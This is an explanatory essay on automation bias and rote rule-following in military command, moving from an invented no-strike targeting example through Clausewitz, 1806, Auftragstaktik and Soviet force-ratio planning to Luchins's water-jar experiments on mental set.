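# Automation bias and rote rule-following in military command

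## Rules, habits and machine advice: the terms and an example

Automation bias is a person's tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants, instead of checking the available evidence. Rote rule-following is an older, related problem in military command, in which an officer carries out a rule correctly without noticing that it does not fit the case. Both can occur when software applies a rule and an officer approves the result. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) point out in *What is Human in Judgment* that armed forces are adopting such software largely for speed, while countries such as the United States keep policies that require human oversight of the use of force. The value of that oversight depends on what the officer does before approving the result.

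### The rules a commander works by

Soldiers work under several kinds of rules, which call for different kinds of obedience. A procedure is a fixed sequence of steps for a particular kind of situation. The U.S. Army's *Doctrine Primer* (2019) gives the example of the nine-line medical evacuation request, which soldiers send in the same format regardless of the circumstances.

A drill is a procedure that soldiers practise repeatedly so that they can carry it out without deliberation. The U.S. Army's *Battle Drills* (2014), a chapter of its handbook for Rangers, defines a battle drill as "a collective action rapidly executed without applying a deliberate decision ...". According to the Army's *Battle Drills and Crew Drills*, it limits drills to situations that need an instant response, such as contact with the enemy or a weapon that stops working.

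Doctrine is the body of teaching on how a force conducts operations, and most of it is guidance that officers must apply with judgment. Rules of engagement are orders on when and how a force may use weapons.

A machine-gun crew illustrates the case for fixed rules. In the U.S. Army's *ATP 3-21.8* (2024), its manual for infantry platoons, a fire command has six elements: alert, direction, description of the target, range, method of fire, and the command to open fire. The gunners repeat each element as they hear it and ask the leader to repeat any they are unsure of. Leaders may shorten the command in combat, but they use all of it in training so that it becomes a habit for the crew. If enemy fire hits the gunner, the assistant gunner takes over the gun at once, which works only because both have learned the same words and motions. Shared rules help officers in the same way. A lieutenant who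 takes over a company at night inherits report formats and map boundaries that the neighbouring units already know. Some of those boundaries exist to stop units from firing on their own side, which is one reason the Army allows no deviation from them.

Restraint is a separate purpose. *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter in a handbook for US military lawyers, explains that rules of engagement convey national policy to a commander who may be unable to reach higher authority. They can be stricter than the law, for instance to avoid provoking an opponent into a wider fight. They also leave much to judgment. A US unit may defend itself against an imminent use of force, but deciding whether force is imminent requires assessing all the facts known at the time, not just matching the wording of a rule to the situation.

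An army requires exact compliance in some matters and judgment in others, sometimes within the same document. The U.S. Army warns that doctrine "becomes a straightjacket" if officers apply it blindly, and that a force which always uses the same approach becomes predictable to its enemy. The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz used the word "methodism" for acting by a standing method instead of judging the particular case.

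### Where the decision comes from, and whether anyone checks

Literal rulebook use, in which an officer decides by consulting a written rule and following its wording, is different from mindless execution, which means carrying out a rule without checking whether its conditions hold or whether it serves its purpose. An officer who consults the rulebook may still make those checks.

An invented example shows how they differ. An army forbids artillery fire within 500 metres of any site on a list of protected places. An enemy mortar is firing from an orchard, and the nearest listed site, a clinic, is 900 metres away. But the list is six weeks old, so it omits a school that opened four weeks ago, 200 metres from the orchard. Four officers, in four identical command posts, receive the same request to fire on the mortar.

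Officer A reads the rule on the card, measures the distance to the clinic, and checks the date on the list. The list is six weeks old and families are returning to the town, so she asks for a fresh picture of the ground before she answers. Officer B reads the same card just as carefully, measures the same 900 metres and ticks the box. Officer C has not looked at the card in a year, but she knows the rule by heart. She considers its purpose, which is to keep shells off patients and pupils, and asks what stands near the orchard, listed or not. Officer D also knows the rule by heart. He has approved dozens of these requests, recalls no listed site near the orchard, and approves this one by habit.

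| | Checks whether the rule fits | Does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Decides from the written rule | A reads the rule, then looks at the list's date | B reads the rule and ticks the box |
| Decides from memory | C asks what the rule is for | D approves by habit |

Every cell has someone in it, so an officer's reliance on the card does not determine whether she checks. The independence claim means only this, and the two may still be correlated in practice. Long repetition could plausibly turn a C into a D, but whether it does is an empirical question that the definitions do not answer.

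B is a difficult case because he broke no rule, and an inspector who had only the card and the list would find no fault in his work. The same is true of D. On most nights no new school has opened, so all four officers give the same correct answer and their records look identical. Mindless execution can therefore have a very low error rate, but B and D have lost the chance to catch an error when one occurs.

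A commander might well distrust C, because officers who may ask what a rule is for may also decide that it does not apply tonight, and then it restrains nobody. This worry has little force in the orchard case, because the rule forbids fire near listed sites and does not order fire anywhere else, so A and C can hold their fire without breaking it. The case is harder if the list includes a school that the enemy has emptied and filled with ammunition. The rule's wording still protects the building, but its purpose no longer seems to. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff address this in *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015): a school that stores weapons forfeits its protection under the law of war, but only the regional commander, or someone with that commander's authority, may approve it for attack. C's job is to report what she has seen and wait, because noticing that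 a rule does not fit does not give her the authority to set it aside.

The same instruction is much more complex than the invented rule. Analysts work out the danger area from tables for each weapon rather than using a single distance like 500 metres. Non-military schools are in the more sensitive of the instruction's two categories of protected facility, and much of the text deals with A's worry about stale information. Regional commands must review their no-strike lists frequently. Analysts must look for known kinds of database error, such as coordinates that mark the city centre inaccurately, or several names for one site. The images behind a damage estimate should be no more than 90 days old, or 180 if the force commander grants a waiver because nothing suggests a change on the ground. Delay in sending out changes to the list raises the risk of unintended damage. Everyone from the commander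 to the weapons operator must look for protected sites near a target before firing, which makes C's question an official requirement. An officer who followed the whole instruction literally would have to do the checking that B leaves out.

### When software applies the rule

Now a program applies the 500-metre rule. It draws a circle round the orchard, finds no listed site inside it, and displays "clear". This is a small step from existing practice. When the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued the instruction in 2015, US forces could already lay the no-strike list over the map in their battle-management systems. The program is a decision-support system, meaning software that sorts information or recommends an action which a person may accept or reject. Each of the four is now an approving officer, the person whose consent the army requires before anyone carries out a machine's recommendation.

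A looks for the date of the list that "clear" is based on. If the screen does not show it, she has to ask someone, which is slower than when the list lay on her desk. B reads the word and ticks the box. He used to at least measure the distance himself. C asks what "clear" means and learns that no *listed* site lies within 500 metres, so she checks the drone picture to see what else is within that distance. D presses the button just as he used to say yes. B and D are rubber-stamping, that is, consenting without making their own assessment.

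B used to work from the card and D from memory, but all four officers now get the answer from the same screen. The only remaining difference is whether they check it.

If the drone picture was on the next monitor, with a playground in plain view, B and D made a commission error: they acted on a wrong recommendation although evidence against it was available. With a different display, the same gap in the list would have led to an omission error, a failure to act because the system gave no alert. Suppose the program flashes a light only when a target lies within 500 metres of a listed site. As the guns work through a night's targets, the playground is visible on the monitor, but no light flashes and nobody halts the fire. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes these errors as the two usual forms of automation bias.

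The definition of automation bias includes the words "more than its accuracy warrants", and how much reliance a program's accuracy warrants depends on the task. Imagine that the program returns 400 "clear" results in a month and that two of them are wrong. An officer who accepts all 400 is right 99.5 per cent of the time. Checking each one for two minutes would take just over thirteen hours and catch two mistakes at best. That would not be worthwhile for an inventory of spare parts, but it would be well worthwhile for schools. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin therefore judge over-reliance against the importance of the task as well as the accuracy of the technology. However, each check also leaves the soldiers under mortar fire for another two minutes.

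An officer can also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, which means rejecting sound automated advice in favour of one's own judgment. Suppose the staff have updated the list, so the program displays "blocked". C drove past the site last spring, remembers an empty building, and overrides the program. Her interest in the rule's purpose does not help her here, and may even make her bolder. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think that aversion can do as much harm in practice as over-reliance, and note that people show it even when they have evidence that the algorithm is more reliable.

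Neither accepting nor rejecting a recommendation is in itself a sign of automation bias or rote rule-following. A and C were right to doubt "clear", and on an ordinary night an officer who has checked will accept it. Because the approvals look alike, trainers can investigate the reasons for them with a planted error, a recommendation they know is wrong and insert in an exercise to see whether the reviewer catches it.

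### Faults that look alike from outside

Suppose the shells hit the school. The log shows that the program displayed "clear" and that an officer approved the mission eight seconds later. This record fits at least three different accounts of what happened, though many people would immediately call it automation bias.

In one case the officer, D, had the drone picture, ten minutes to spare and orders to look, but did not look. This is automation bias in the strict sense, over-reliance by an individual, and it makes sense to retrain D or change the screen so that he has to record what he checked.

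In another, the brigade has a standing order to approve within ten seconds when the display shows "clear" and to leave queries to the staff. Under that order A would have pressed the button as fast as D, whether or not she trusted the program. Retraining her would achieve nothing, because she did what her training required. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin likewise treat over-reliance as human error unless standing procedures instruct operators to carry out the algorithm's recommendations without critical thinking. The 2024 brief by Kahn and colleagues goes further and counts an organisation's training, doctrine and certification among the causes of automation bias, with the US Army's Patriot missile crews and the Navy's Aegis crews as contrasting examples. On that wider usage an army can have the bias while each of its officers merely obeys, but on either usage it is the order that needs correcting.

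In the remaining history, A is careful but her data is bad. The school opened nine days ago in a former warehouse. The list is two days old, the aerial picture is 70 days old and so within the American limit of 90 days, bad weather has grounded the drone, and no report mentions pupils. A checks everything she has and approves. No reviewer could have detected the error. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, targeting staff owe the precautions that are practicable given the information reasonably available at the time, and A took them. If anyone is at fault, it is someone among the people who collect the data and pass it on. A tighter limit on the age of pictures might have helped. The American limit covers only pictures and sets no standard for refreshing the database itself.

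Real cases are seldom so easy to classify. In the 2024 brief, Kahn and colleagues use a civilian example, the British Post Office, where a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement. They class it as automation bias because people accepted the system's errors despite substantial evidence that it was wrong. They also quote a researcher on the case who blames a gross failure of management, and both explanations can be true. To tell the faults apart, an investigator needs information that a log of approvals and their times does not contain: what evidence the officer could have reached in the time available, what the orders required the officer to do with the recommendation, and whether a careful colleague at the same screens would have decided otherwise.

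## Drill, doctrine and the commander's judgment, 1806 to the Cold War

Long before any machine advised them, officers argued about when to follow a method and when to judge the case. Clausewitz gave the question a short chapter in *On War*. He had served in the Prussian army that Napoleon destroyed in 1806, and the chapter ends with that defeat.

### Clausewitz on methodism

Clausewitz starts by ranking the kinds of guidance that people act on, with law at the top. A law is a fixed relation between things and their effects when the aim is to understand the world, and a command or prohibition when the aim is to act. A principle keeps the sense of a law but not its fixed form, so whoever applies it has to work out where it does not apply. His tactical examples are keeping cavalry away from infantry that has not yet broken, firing only within effective range, and saving as much strength as possible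 for the end of the fight. A commander should always have these principles in mind, though none of them holds in every case.

Clausewitz uses "rule" in two senses. One is much the same as a principle. The other links a visible sign to something the officer cannot see. For example, if the enemy begins hitching up his guns in the middle of a fight, he is probably about to withdraw, so the officer should press the attack. The officer infers the withdrawal from the guns alone, so an enemy who knows the rule can hitch up a few to mislead him. Regulations rank below rules and settle small matters too numerous for any general law, such as formations and field service. Method, the last category, is a standing way of doing something, chosen from several possible ones. Methodism means letting such methods decide an action, in place of a general principle or an order for the occasion.

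Clausewitz then removes law from the list for the conduct of war, because war varies too much for anything so general, but he keeps the rest.

A method makes sense only if the cases it covers are alike in the ways that matter. Some always differ, so a good method fits the most probable case and is right on average. After enough repetition, Clausewitz writes, it works like a piece of machinery, which "in the end does that which is right almost unwittingly". He means this largely as praise, and it comes close to describing officers B and D in the orchard example.

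Clausewitz wants method in the lower ranks for several reasons. Commanders act largely on conjecture because the enemy hides much of what they need to know. Even with full knowledge, they would have no time to adjust to all of it, so they have to plan for what is likely. An army also has far more lieutenants than generals and cannot expect mature judgment from all of them. A method close to the regulations guides junior officers and keeps them from acting on wild ideas in a trade where learning from experience can mean heavy losses. Repetition also makes troops quick, precise and steady, which reduces friction, his word for the small hindrances that slow down everything an army does.

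At higher levels of command, the argument from averages counts against method, because being right on average is enough only where there are many cases. Suppose a method for posting sentries works nine times in ten. An army that uses it a thousand times will have about a hundred badly guarded nights, most of them harmless, and will save its officers a great deal of thinking. A general who fights one decisive battle by a method with the same record runs a one-in-ten risk of losing the war, with no later battles to make up for it. Clausewitz compared the two situations to those of a mower, who cuts a field of stalks without regard to the shape of each one, and a woodcutter, who has to look at the particular tree.

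Clausewitz accepts some fixed methods even from generals. A general may set a standard order of battle or a standard layout of outposts, which binds him as well as his subordinates, provided it rests on the general properties of troops and weapons. But Clausewitz calls a plan for a war or a campaign worthless if it comes "all ready made as if from a machine".

In his account, method still spreads to senior command because senior officers lack a usable theory. Sensible men reject the theorists as impractical and inconsistent, and a general with only experience to guide him copies what a great commander did. Frederick the Great's generals kept attacking in the oblique order, and Napoleon's lieutenants kept charging in concentrated masses. Part of any such method is personal to its inventor and may not suit an imitator. Imitators also keep using it after it has stopped being useful, because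 circumstances change too gradually for them to notice.

### The generals of 1806

Half a century before 1806, Frederick the Great won famous victories with the oblique order, in which an army advances against the enemy's flank with one strengthened wing and holds the other back. On 14 October 1806 the French beat the Prussians and their Saxon allies in two battles, at Jena and at Auerstedt. According to Clausewitz, four Prussian commanders in that campaign all attacked in Frederick's oblique order and between them ruined Prince Hohenlohe's army: Prince Louis at Saalfeld, and Tauentzien, Grawert and Rüchel around Jena. He calls their conduct "the most downright stupidity to which methodicism ever led".

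Some of the army's habits support the charge. In 1803 Field Marshal von Möllendorff forbade the infantry to aim and ordered them to hold their muskets level and their heads up. But that same year Hohenlohe, whose army was supposedly ruined by methodism, introduced skirmishers into his Silesian regiments. Soefje's *Prussian Reformist Sentiment Before 1806* (2025) describes officers who watched the French wars during eleven years of peace and looked for ways to keep their own army ready. Hallmark's *The Prusso-Saxon Army and the Battles of Jena and Auerstädt* draws on recent scholarship to argue that the soldiers fought well enough and that their tactics were less outdated than many historians have claimed.

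Prussia also had problems that a different formation could not have solved. King Frederick William III declared war without consulting his Russian ally, so no Russian troops could help him. World History Encyclopedia's *Battle of Jena-Auerstedt* lists 65,000 men under the Duke of Brunswick and 45,000 under Hohenlohe, with 35,000 more left to guard Westphalia and Hesse. Three officers shared the post of chief of staff, and the army took more than a month to settle its final order of battle.

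Clausewitz gave a wider explanation in the history that appeared in English as *Excerpts from Notes on Prussia in Her Grand Catastrophe of 1806* (1922). He wrote it in about 1823–25, and its criticism of the Prussian state was so inflammatory that nobody could publish it in Prussia until the 1880s. He was judging with hindsight, and on the eve of the campaign he had been as confident as most of his colleagues.

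The events of 1806 support Clausewitz only in part. The oblique order may explain the collapse of Hohenlohe's army, but Clausewitz does not use it to explain Auerstedt, where the main Prussian army lost on the same day. Nor does he show what the four generals were thinking. A general who chooses the oblique order after studying the ground gives the same commands as one who knows no other way to attack, so the formation alone is weak evidence of methodism, just as a quick approval is weak evidence of automation bias. Strict obedience also did not always lead to defeat that October. The French Marshal Bernadotte, within earshot of both battles, kept to his last written orders and did not help Marshal Davout at Auerstedt. The French still won both battles, though Bernadotte's choice remains controversial.

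### Stating the aim or fixing the steps

One remedy for methodism is to tell a subordinate what to achieve and let him decide how. The German army came to call this *Auftragstaktik*, from *Auftrag*, a task with its purpose. Stahel's *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, which draws on the historian Stephan Leistenschneider, traces it to 1858 rather than directly to the reforms that followed the defeat of 1806. In 1858 the Prince Regent ordered Prussian generals to oppose premature intervention by superiors, because it kept subordinates from learning independence. The order soon had a tactical use as well. Breech-loading rifles made the battlefield so deadly that the army had to replace its columns with smaller groups, whose leaders could not wait for a general to direct them.

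Many officers found the new freedom uncomfortable. In August 1870, on the eve of the battle of Gravelotte, General von Goeben complained that people often said "No step without an order", while he kept telling his subordinate generals to act independently.

After the wars of unification, the German army argued about how much independence subordinates should have. Generals von Scherff and von Boguslawski led the "normal-tacticians", who wanted binding regulations for a standard form of attack. *The Auftragstaktik Problem*, an online history of the Imperial German Army, explains that they expected modern fire to scatter attacking troops and wanted detailed orders to hold them together. An attack needs numbers and firepower at the same place and time, and it may get neither if every company commander improvises. One normal-tactician argued that even brilliant leaders would achieve little with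 troops who had no practised formations and no firm control of their fire. The normal-tacticians also feared for discipline. General von Schlichting opposed them and urged independence for small units.

The army adopted the reformers' view in its 1888 manual, but the debate continued. *Infantry Doctrine-5*, from the same online history, describes a later critic who thought it too generous to allow 80 per cent of officers such freedom of decision. It also describes a rewrite of the manual under General von Bülow. In Stahel's account, the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War, which the Germans studied closely, finally settled the theoretical debate, and the army wrote the principle into its drill regulations again in 1906.

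Stahel's best evidence of how officers actually used their freedom comes from Marco Sigg, who traced the practice from the wars of unification to 1945. Sigg found little independent action at the lower tactical levels. In the three Second World War divisions he studied, radio and the habit of leading from the front let senior officers direct their subordinates closely. A training document from 1944 put deviation from orders at 5 per cent. At the higher, operational levels, Sigg found that senior commanders went well beyond their orders and sometimes against them, and in every operation he examined they exaggerated what an attack could achieve. His three divisions spent most of the period defending on the Eastern Front in 1942 and 1943, so they may not be representative of the rest of the army.

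This is roughly the distribution that Clausewitz wanted, with lower ranks following routine and higher ranks using judgment, but that judgment was often bad. German training may have made it worse by treating passivity as a more serious fault than a wrong action. An officer who always acts on his own initiative because good officers do so is also following a method, and Schlichting himself had warned against making independence an absolute law.

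Between the world wars France chose the opposite course. Its generals expected modern firepower to favour the defence and had to rely on conscripts, so they adopted the "methodical battle", which Small Wars Journal describes as highly rigid. Units advanced by phase lines to a strict timetable, and junior officers reported upwards before taking any initiative. Official instructions of 1936 allowed somewhat more room for manoeuvre but kept the system. *Trying Not to Lose It*, which surveys explanations for France's six-week defeat by Germany in 1940, finds that military studies have mostly blamed doctrine and tactics. Doughty, in *De Gaulle's Concept of a Mobile, Professional Army*, notes that the two sides had about the same number of tanks, and blames a French failure to see what mechanised warfare could do. Intersec (2024) instead cites the historian Don Alexander, who attributed the German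 victory on the Meuse to bad strategy, and takes the battle of Gembloux in Belgium as a fairer test of French tactics. According to The Strategy Bridge's *Were the French Really Doomed to Defeat in 1940?*, the French fought by their doctrine at Gembloux and more than matched their opponents. This is good evidence that the method worked in the kind of battle it was meant for, but much weaker evidence of how the same officers would have coped with a battle they had not expected, such as the one at Sedan.

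### The Soviet attempt to make command calculable

Clausewitz had ruled out laws for the conduct of war, but Soviet theorists believed in them, and Russian planners still do. Red Diamond (2025), a US Army training publication, explains that these planners look to history for "law-governed" patterns they can use to predict the effect of different force ratios.

*The Russian Military Decision-Making Process & Automated Command and Control* (McDermott and Bartles, 2020) compares the resulting system to an American football team with a playbook. Units rehearse a set of standard manoeuvres from the combat regulations. The commander picks one, marks it on a map and adjusts it to the ground and the enemy. A small staff then works out the details with nomograms, which are charts with several scales. An officer lays a ruler across the values he knows and reads off the one he needs, such as how long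 a march will take or how much artillery fire will destroy a given share of a target.

*The Use of Mathematical Methods by Staffs* (Tatarchenko, 1976) shows what a Soviet staff was supposed to do. Tatarchenko, an engineer colonel, wrote the article in 1969 for a secret journal of the Ministry of Defence, and the CIA later translated it. He estimated that a staff preparing an operation spent 65 to 75 per cent of its effort on gathering information, 20 to 25 per cent on computing and only 5 to 15 per cent on analysis. He wanted to speed up the gathering and computing, which in his view existed to serve the analysis. He warned that conclusions officers reached without calculating first could be "subjective", by which he meant that nothing guaranteed them against error.

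A calculation in his scheme needed a criterion, the quantity by which the commander would judge the outcome, and a standard, the value that quantity had to reach. For a small target, he gave a typical standard of about a 70 per cent chance of destroying its main element, or 90 per cent if the target included weapons that could attack. For larger targets, damage of up to 30 per cent counted as neutralising them, 30 to 70 per cent as putting them out of action, and more than 70 per cent as destroying them. The staff then ran the calculation several times with the same method but different data, and compared the results with the standard.

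To save time, Tatarchenko wanted staffs to work through the most probable situations in advance and put the results on index cards. When a task arrived, an officer would start from a ready-made variant and refine it, though an officer in a hurry could easily skip the refining. The cards were almost exactly what Clausewitz meant by a method, a standing answer that fits the most likely case, and they were meant for the headquarters of whole armies.

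The scheme still required judgment. The commander had to set criteria and standards to suit the situation, and the staff had to check its data and analyse the results. Tatarchenko also complained that officers still set standards too high. A nuclear strike that destroyed 20 to 25 per cent of the tanks in a moving force might also put half the tank crews and all the vehicle radios out of action, so a commander who insisted on destroying more tanks was wasting warheads. His article cannot show how often real staffs took this much care.

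Druzhinin and Kontorov (1975), in *Decision making and automation, concept, algorithm, decision (Soviet view)*, extended the approach from staff calculations to the decision itself. The book came out in Moscow in 1972, and the US Air Force translated it. Its subjects include information theory, game theory, the limits of human perception and memory, and a step-by-step program for reaching an operational decision. Druzhinin and Kontorov preferred to ask how possible a given enemy action was rather than what the enemy intended to do.

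CIA's *Review of Decision (A Soviet View)* (1975), written by an American intelligence officer, called the book the best synthesis of the subject he had read. He feared that if Soviet officers put it into practice, their "national nervous system" would be far superior to the American one. He also noticed how closely the decision program followed the standard estimate of the situation that American officers learned in training. This weakens the idea that the Soviets had found a new way of thinking, because what they wanted to automate was partly a checklist that both armies already used. Soviet officers were less enthusiastic about the equipment they had. In an article the CIA translated as *Speeding Up the Automation of Control Processes in Ground Forces Formations* (1976), five of them commented on OPYT, an early system for automating troop control, and the consensus was to use it only as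 a stopgap.

### A force ratio, worked through

The calculation most closely associated with Soviet planning is the correlation of forces and means. RAND's *Russian Assessments and Applications of the Correlation of Forces and Means* defines it as the military balance between two opponents, which planners can work out for the whole world or for a single sector. Because one side's tank may be worth more than the other's, Soviet analysts multiplied the number of weapons by "coefficients of commensurability". The CIA's *Determining the Balance of Forces in Ground Forces Large Units in an Operation* (1976), another translated article, derives coefficients for whole divisions by modelling a clash between a Soviet division and various foreign ones.

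A simple version, with invented numbers, takes one of the attacker's tanks as the unit and gives it a value of 1.

| | Attacker | Points | Defender | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 90 × 1.0 | 90 | 30 × 1.2 | 36 |
| Infantry fighting vehicles | 120 × 0.5 | 60 | 40 × 0.5 | 20 |
| Guns | 36 × 1.5 | 54 | 12 × 1.0 | 12 |
| Total | | 204 | | 68 |

The attacker has 204 points of strength to the defender's 68, a ratio of 3 to 1. Suppose the norm for an attack, which every staff officer knows by heart, is also 3 to 1. The attack looks feasible until the staff multiplies the defender's strength by 1.5 because the defending troops have dug in. That raises it to 102 points and lowers the ratio to 2 to 1.

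The attacker could bring up reinforcements until he has 306 points, one and a half times his current total. Or he could shell the defenders until they are down to 68 points, a loss of a third of their strength, which by Tatarchenko's standards would put them out of action. He can read the number of shells needed from a nomogram, and so turn a general worry about trenches into a specific order to the artillery within minutes.

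This speed is a large part of the attraction. McDermott and Bartles report that Russian planners believe the most advanced foreign armies can produce a battle plan in eight hours, and aim to produce their own in under six. They conclude from the Second World War that events overtake even the best plans, so a commander who can order a rehearsed manoeuvre at once will often beat one who is still coordinating a better plan. Shared standards also help different staffs work together, because tank and artillery officers mean the same thing by "neutralise". An officer of average ability can also look up an answer he would not have worked out under fire, which was Clausewitz's own argument for method in the lower ranks.

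The calculation can also restrain a commander who is too bold. The German generals in Sigg's study consistently overrated their attacks, and they might have benefited from a staff officer showing them a calculated ratio of 2 to 1.

But the answer depends heavily on the coefficients. If trenches multiply the defenders' strength by 1.2 instead of 1.5, the ratio is 2.5 to 1. If they double it, the ratio is 1.5 to 1. Past battles and exercises can suggest a typical value, but somebody still has to judge whether these trenches are typical, and the final figure looks just as precise if nobody does.

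Some of the sharpest criticism came from within the Soviet army. Colonel Shcherbakov, whose article *Determining the Balance of Forces and Means* (1976) the CIA also translated, thought the idea of coefficients very progressive but objected to reducing a whole division to one number, because that number adds up weapons that do different jobs. A West German motorised infantry division scored highly partly because it had so many antitank weapons, which are very useful against a tank attack but much less useful for other purposes. In the worked example, if the defender's 68 points consisted entirely of antitank missiles, the ratio would be the same, but leading the attack with tanks would be far more dangerous. Shcherbakov complained that a commander could not learn from a single total where either side was weak or which weapons would decide the fight. He wanted staffs to compare weapon with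 weapon in some situations, such as beating off a counterattack, and to estimate each side's losses before comparing the combined forces.

McDermott and Bartles also describe weaknesses in the system around the calculation. Junior leaders can manage with rehearsed drills, but the commander above them must be highly capable, because he does the planning himself and a strong staff cannot make up for his failings as it might in the US Army. Russian commanders also tend to wait until they have enough information before they begin, which could leave them poorly placed against an enemy who disrupts the flow of information. And because Soviet tactics were so standardised, Western intelligence services could learn them as templates from the regulations, adjust the templates for ground and weather, and make a fair guess at what a Soviet battalion would do next.

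### Battle drills and doctrine in the U.S. Army

American manuals today separate what soldiers should do by routine from what officers should think about. The Army's manual for infantry platoons, as quoted by Task & Purpose, defines battle drills as "standardized collective actions made in response to common battle occurrences". Soldiers carry them out without deliberating first, as in the Army's older handbook for Rangers. The Army has 14 of these drills and expects every soldier, from private to general, to know them. Battle Order's *ATP 3-21.8 Infantry Rifle Platoon and Squad* lists a June 2025 version of the manual, written for infantry brigade combat teams.

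Even so, a drill leaves the leader some decisions. The U.S. Army's Ranger Handbook states that battle drills "require leaders to make decisions rapidly" and to give short spoken orders. A platoon leader who comes under fire has to recognise whether this is an ambush or stray shots from a neighbouring unit before he can call for the right drill. In the 1940s, psychologists began to test whether long practice weakens such recognition.

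Doctrine leaves officers more freedom. The edition of the US Defense Department's dictionary quoted in DAML (2001) calls doctrine "authoritative" but says it "requires judgment in application". An officer therefore needs a reason to depart from doctrine, but following it does not by itself excuse a bad decision. The Modern War Institute at West Point similarly describes doctrine's principles as a starting point for new problems, not as checklists. An older US Army infantry manual kept some of this freedom even at the level of detail, distinguishing a technique, "A WAY" of doing something, from a procedure, "THE WAY".

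The U.S. Army keeps battle drills for platoons and smaller units, while McDermott and Bartles describe Russian tactics as standardised drills up to the level of the battalion, which has several hundred soldiers. A Russian battalion commander can therefore start moving sooner than an American one, but has more to lose if the drill he picks does not suit the situation.

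## How a practised rule becomes a habit: arguments and experiments, 1942–1989

Practice makes soldiers faster, but it may also make them worse at noticing when a situation differs from the one they practised for. The American psychologist Abraham Luchins tested this with arithmetic puzzles in *Mechanization in Problem Solving* (1942). People practised one method on a series of similar problems, then were given problems that required a different method. He called the effect *Einstellung*, a German word for a mental set, in which a familiar method comes to mind first and prevents people from finding a better one.

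### Luchins's water jars

Each problem gives the sizes of three unmarked jars, A, B and C, and asks for an exact amount of water. In the first practice problem the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the target is 100. The solver fills B, pours from it to fill A once and C twice, and has 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100 units left. This rule, B − A − 2C, solves all five practice problems, and the later problems look just like them.

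| Jars A, B and C | Target | B − A − 2C gives | A − C gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21, 127, 3 | 100 | 100 | 18 |
| 23, 49, 3 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 28, 76, 3 | 25 | 42 | 25 |

The long rule still works with jars of 23, 49 and 3, but the solver could simply fill A and pour off enough to fill C. A solver who keeps using the long rule with jars of 28, 76 and 3 gets the wrong amount.

Luchins and Luchins (1996), in *Einstellungs-Effekte*, give figures for 79 Brooklyn College students from the 1942 study. On the two test problems that allowed either method, 82 per cent of the students' answers used the long rule. On the 28-76-3 problem, 56 per cent of the students found no solution in the two and a half minutes allowed. These students were probably more set in the long rule than most, because they had all used it on the last two practice problems, which had other solutions too. But Shulman (1951),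 in *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving*, cites 77 per cent, close to the 82 per cent here, for another of Luchins's groups, a class of college freshmen. Control groups who had not practised the long rule tended to find the short one.

In *On Being Wertheimer's Student*, Luchins recalls that one of his thesis examiners thought such large differences had to be a mistake. Luchins repeated the experiment in one of the examiner's own classes and asked for a show of hands. Most of the students had used the roundabout method. The examiner was amazed, but still suspected that Luchins had failed to control a variable.

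Shulman objected more persuasively that a student who knows the long rule can apply it in a few seconds and might need longer to discover the short one, so keeping to the rule may be sensible. *Rule-Governed Performance and Sensitivity to Contingencies* (1994) supports him. In that experiment, students told that one elaborate formula would solve every problem worked quickly, missed the more efficient solutions, and said they had kept to the formula for speed and convenience. The 82 per cent is therefore weak evidence of blindness. The failures on the 28-76-3 problem are much stronger evidence, because there the habit kept the students from finding the answer.

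Luchins believed that the amount of practice made no difference after the first problem. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, tested this by giving 81 students between 0 and 40 practice problems. Without practice, 76 per cent took the short way on both of the early test problems, and 95 per cent solved the 28-76-3 problem. After ten practice problems, nobody took the short way on both, though everyone still solved 28-76-3. After forty, 7 per cent took the short way and 43 per cent solved 28-76-3. The six groups averaged only 13 or 14 students each, so the exact percentages mean little, but the pattern suggests that habit affects which method people choose well before it limits which problems they can solve. Students given forty practice problems also became faster, solving their last one in about 18 seconds, compared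 with 41 seconds for students given only five.

Some theories of skill predict that flexibility returns once a method has become automatic, because the person then has attention to spare. The same reasoning is also an argument for military drill. Crooks and McNeil found no sign that flexibility returned, but forty puzzles is far less practice than a gun crew gets, so their experiment cannot show whether it returns in soldiers.

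Hurry and stress seem to make the effect worse. Luchins found that people under time pressure kept more to the long method, and Shulman describes several studies from 1950 in which threats to people's self-esteem made them more rigid. Luchins and Luchins later gave the jar problems to 18 people at the US Military Academy at West Point, with 100 seconds for each problem. Four of them failed the 28-76-3 problem, against one of 18 at an engineering college who had the full 150 seconds. The groups were small and came from different institutions, so the difference could have other causes. Students who worked at a computer terminal also showed more of the effect than those who worked on paper without time pressure, and one of them said the computer had practically hypnotised him. But the effect was weaker overall than in 1942. Among the recent students who had kept to the rule through the last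 practice problems, only 14 per cent failed 28-76-3. Luchins and Luchins suggest that schools relied less on drill by then, or that some students had already read about the puzzle.

Warnings helped somewhat. When Luchins told people "Don't be blind", more than half found the short solution, according to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022). Other remedies did little. Luchins and his wife Edith had little success even with real jars and water, and they call such attempts mostly ineffective in their 1950 abstract, which Psychology Software Tools reproduces. They also repeat his 1942 warning there about cases where "instead of the individual mastering the habit, the habit masters the individual".

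Warnings have only a limited effect, possibly because people believe they are looking for alternatives when they are not. *Using position rather than color at the traffic light* summarises eye-tracking work on the jar problems, in which solvers who never switched kept their attention on the parts of the practised solution. Bilalić and McLeod (2014), in *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, argue that familiar ideas can stop people from noticing better ones. In their experiments, strong chess players said they were searching for a quicker win while their eyes kept returning to the squares of the familiar one. An officer who says he considered other explanations may likewise be sincere but mistaken.

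### Ryle on drill and training

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished habits, which people build up by drill, from intelligent capacities, which they build up by training. A recruit learns to slope arms (bring the rifle to his shoulder) by repeating the same motions until he can do it without thinking. Each performance is a copy of the one before. Training, which a soldier needs in order to read a map, also involves repetition, but the teacher uses criticism and example to develop the pupil's own judgment, and the pupil goes on learning from each performance.

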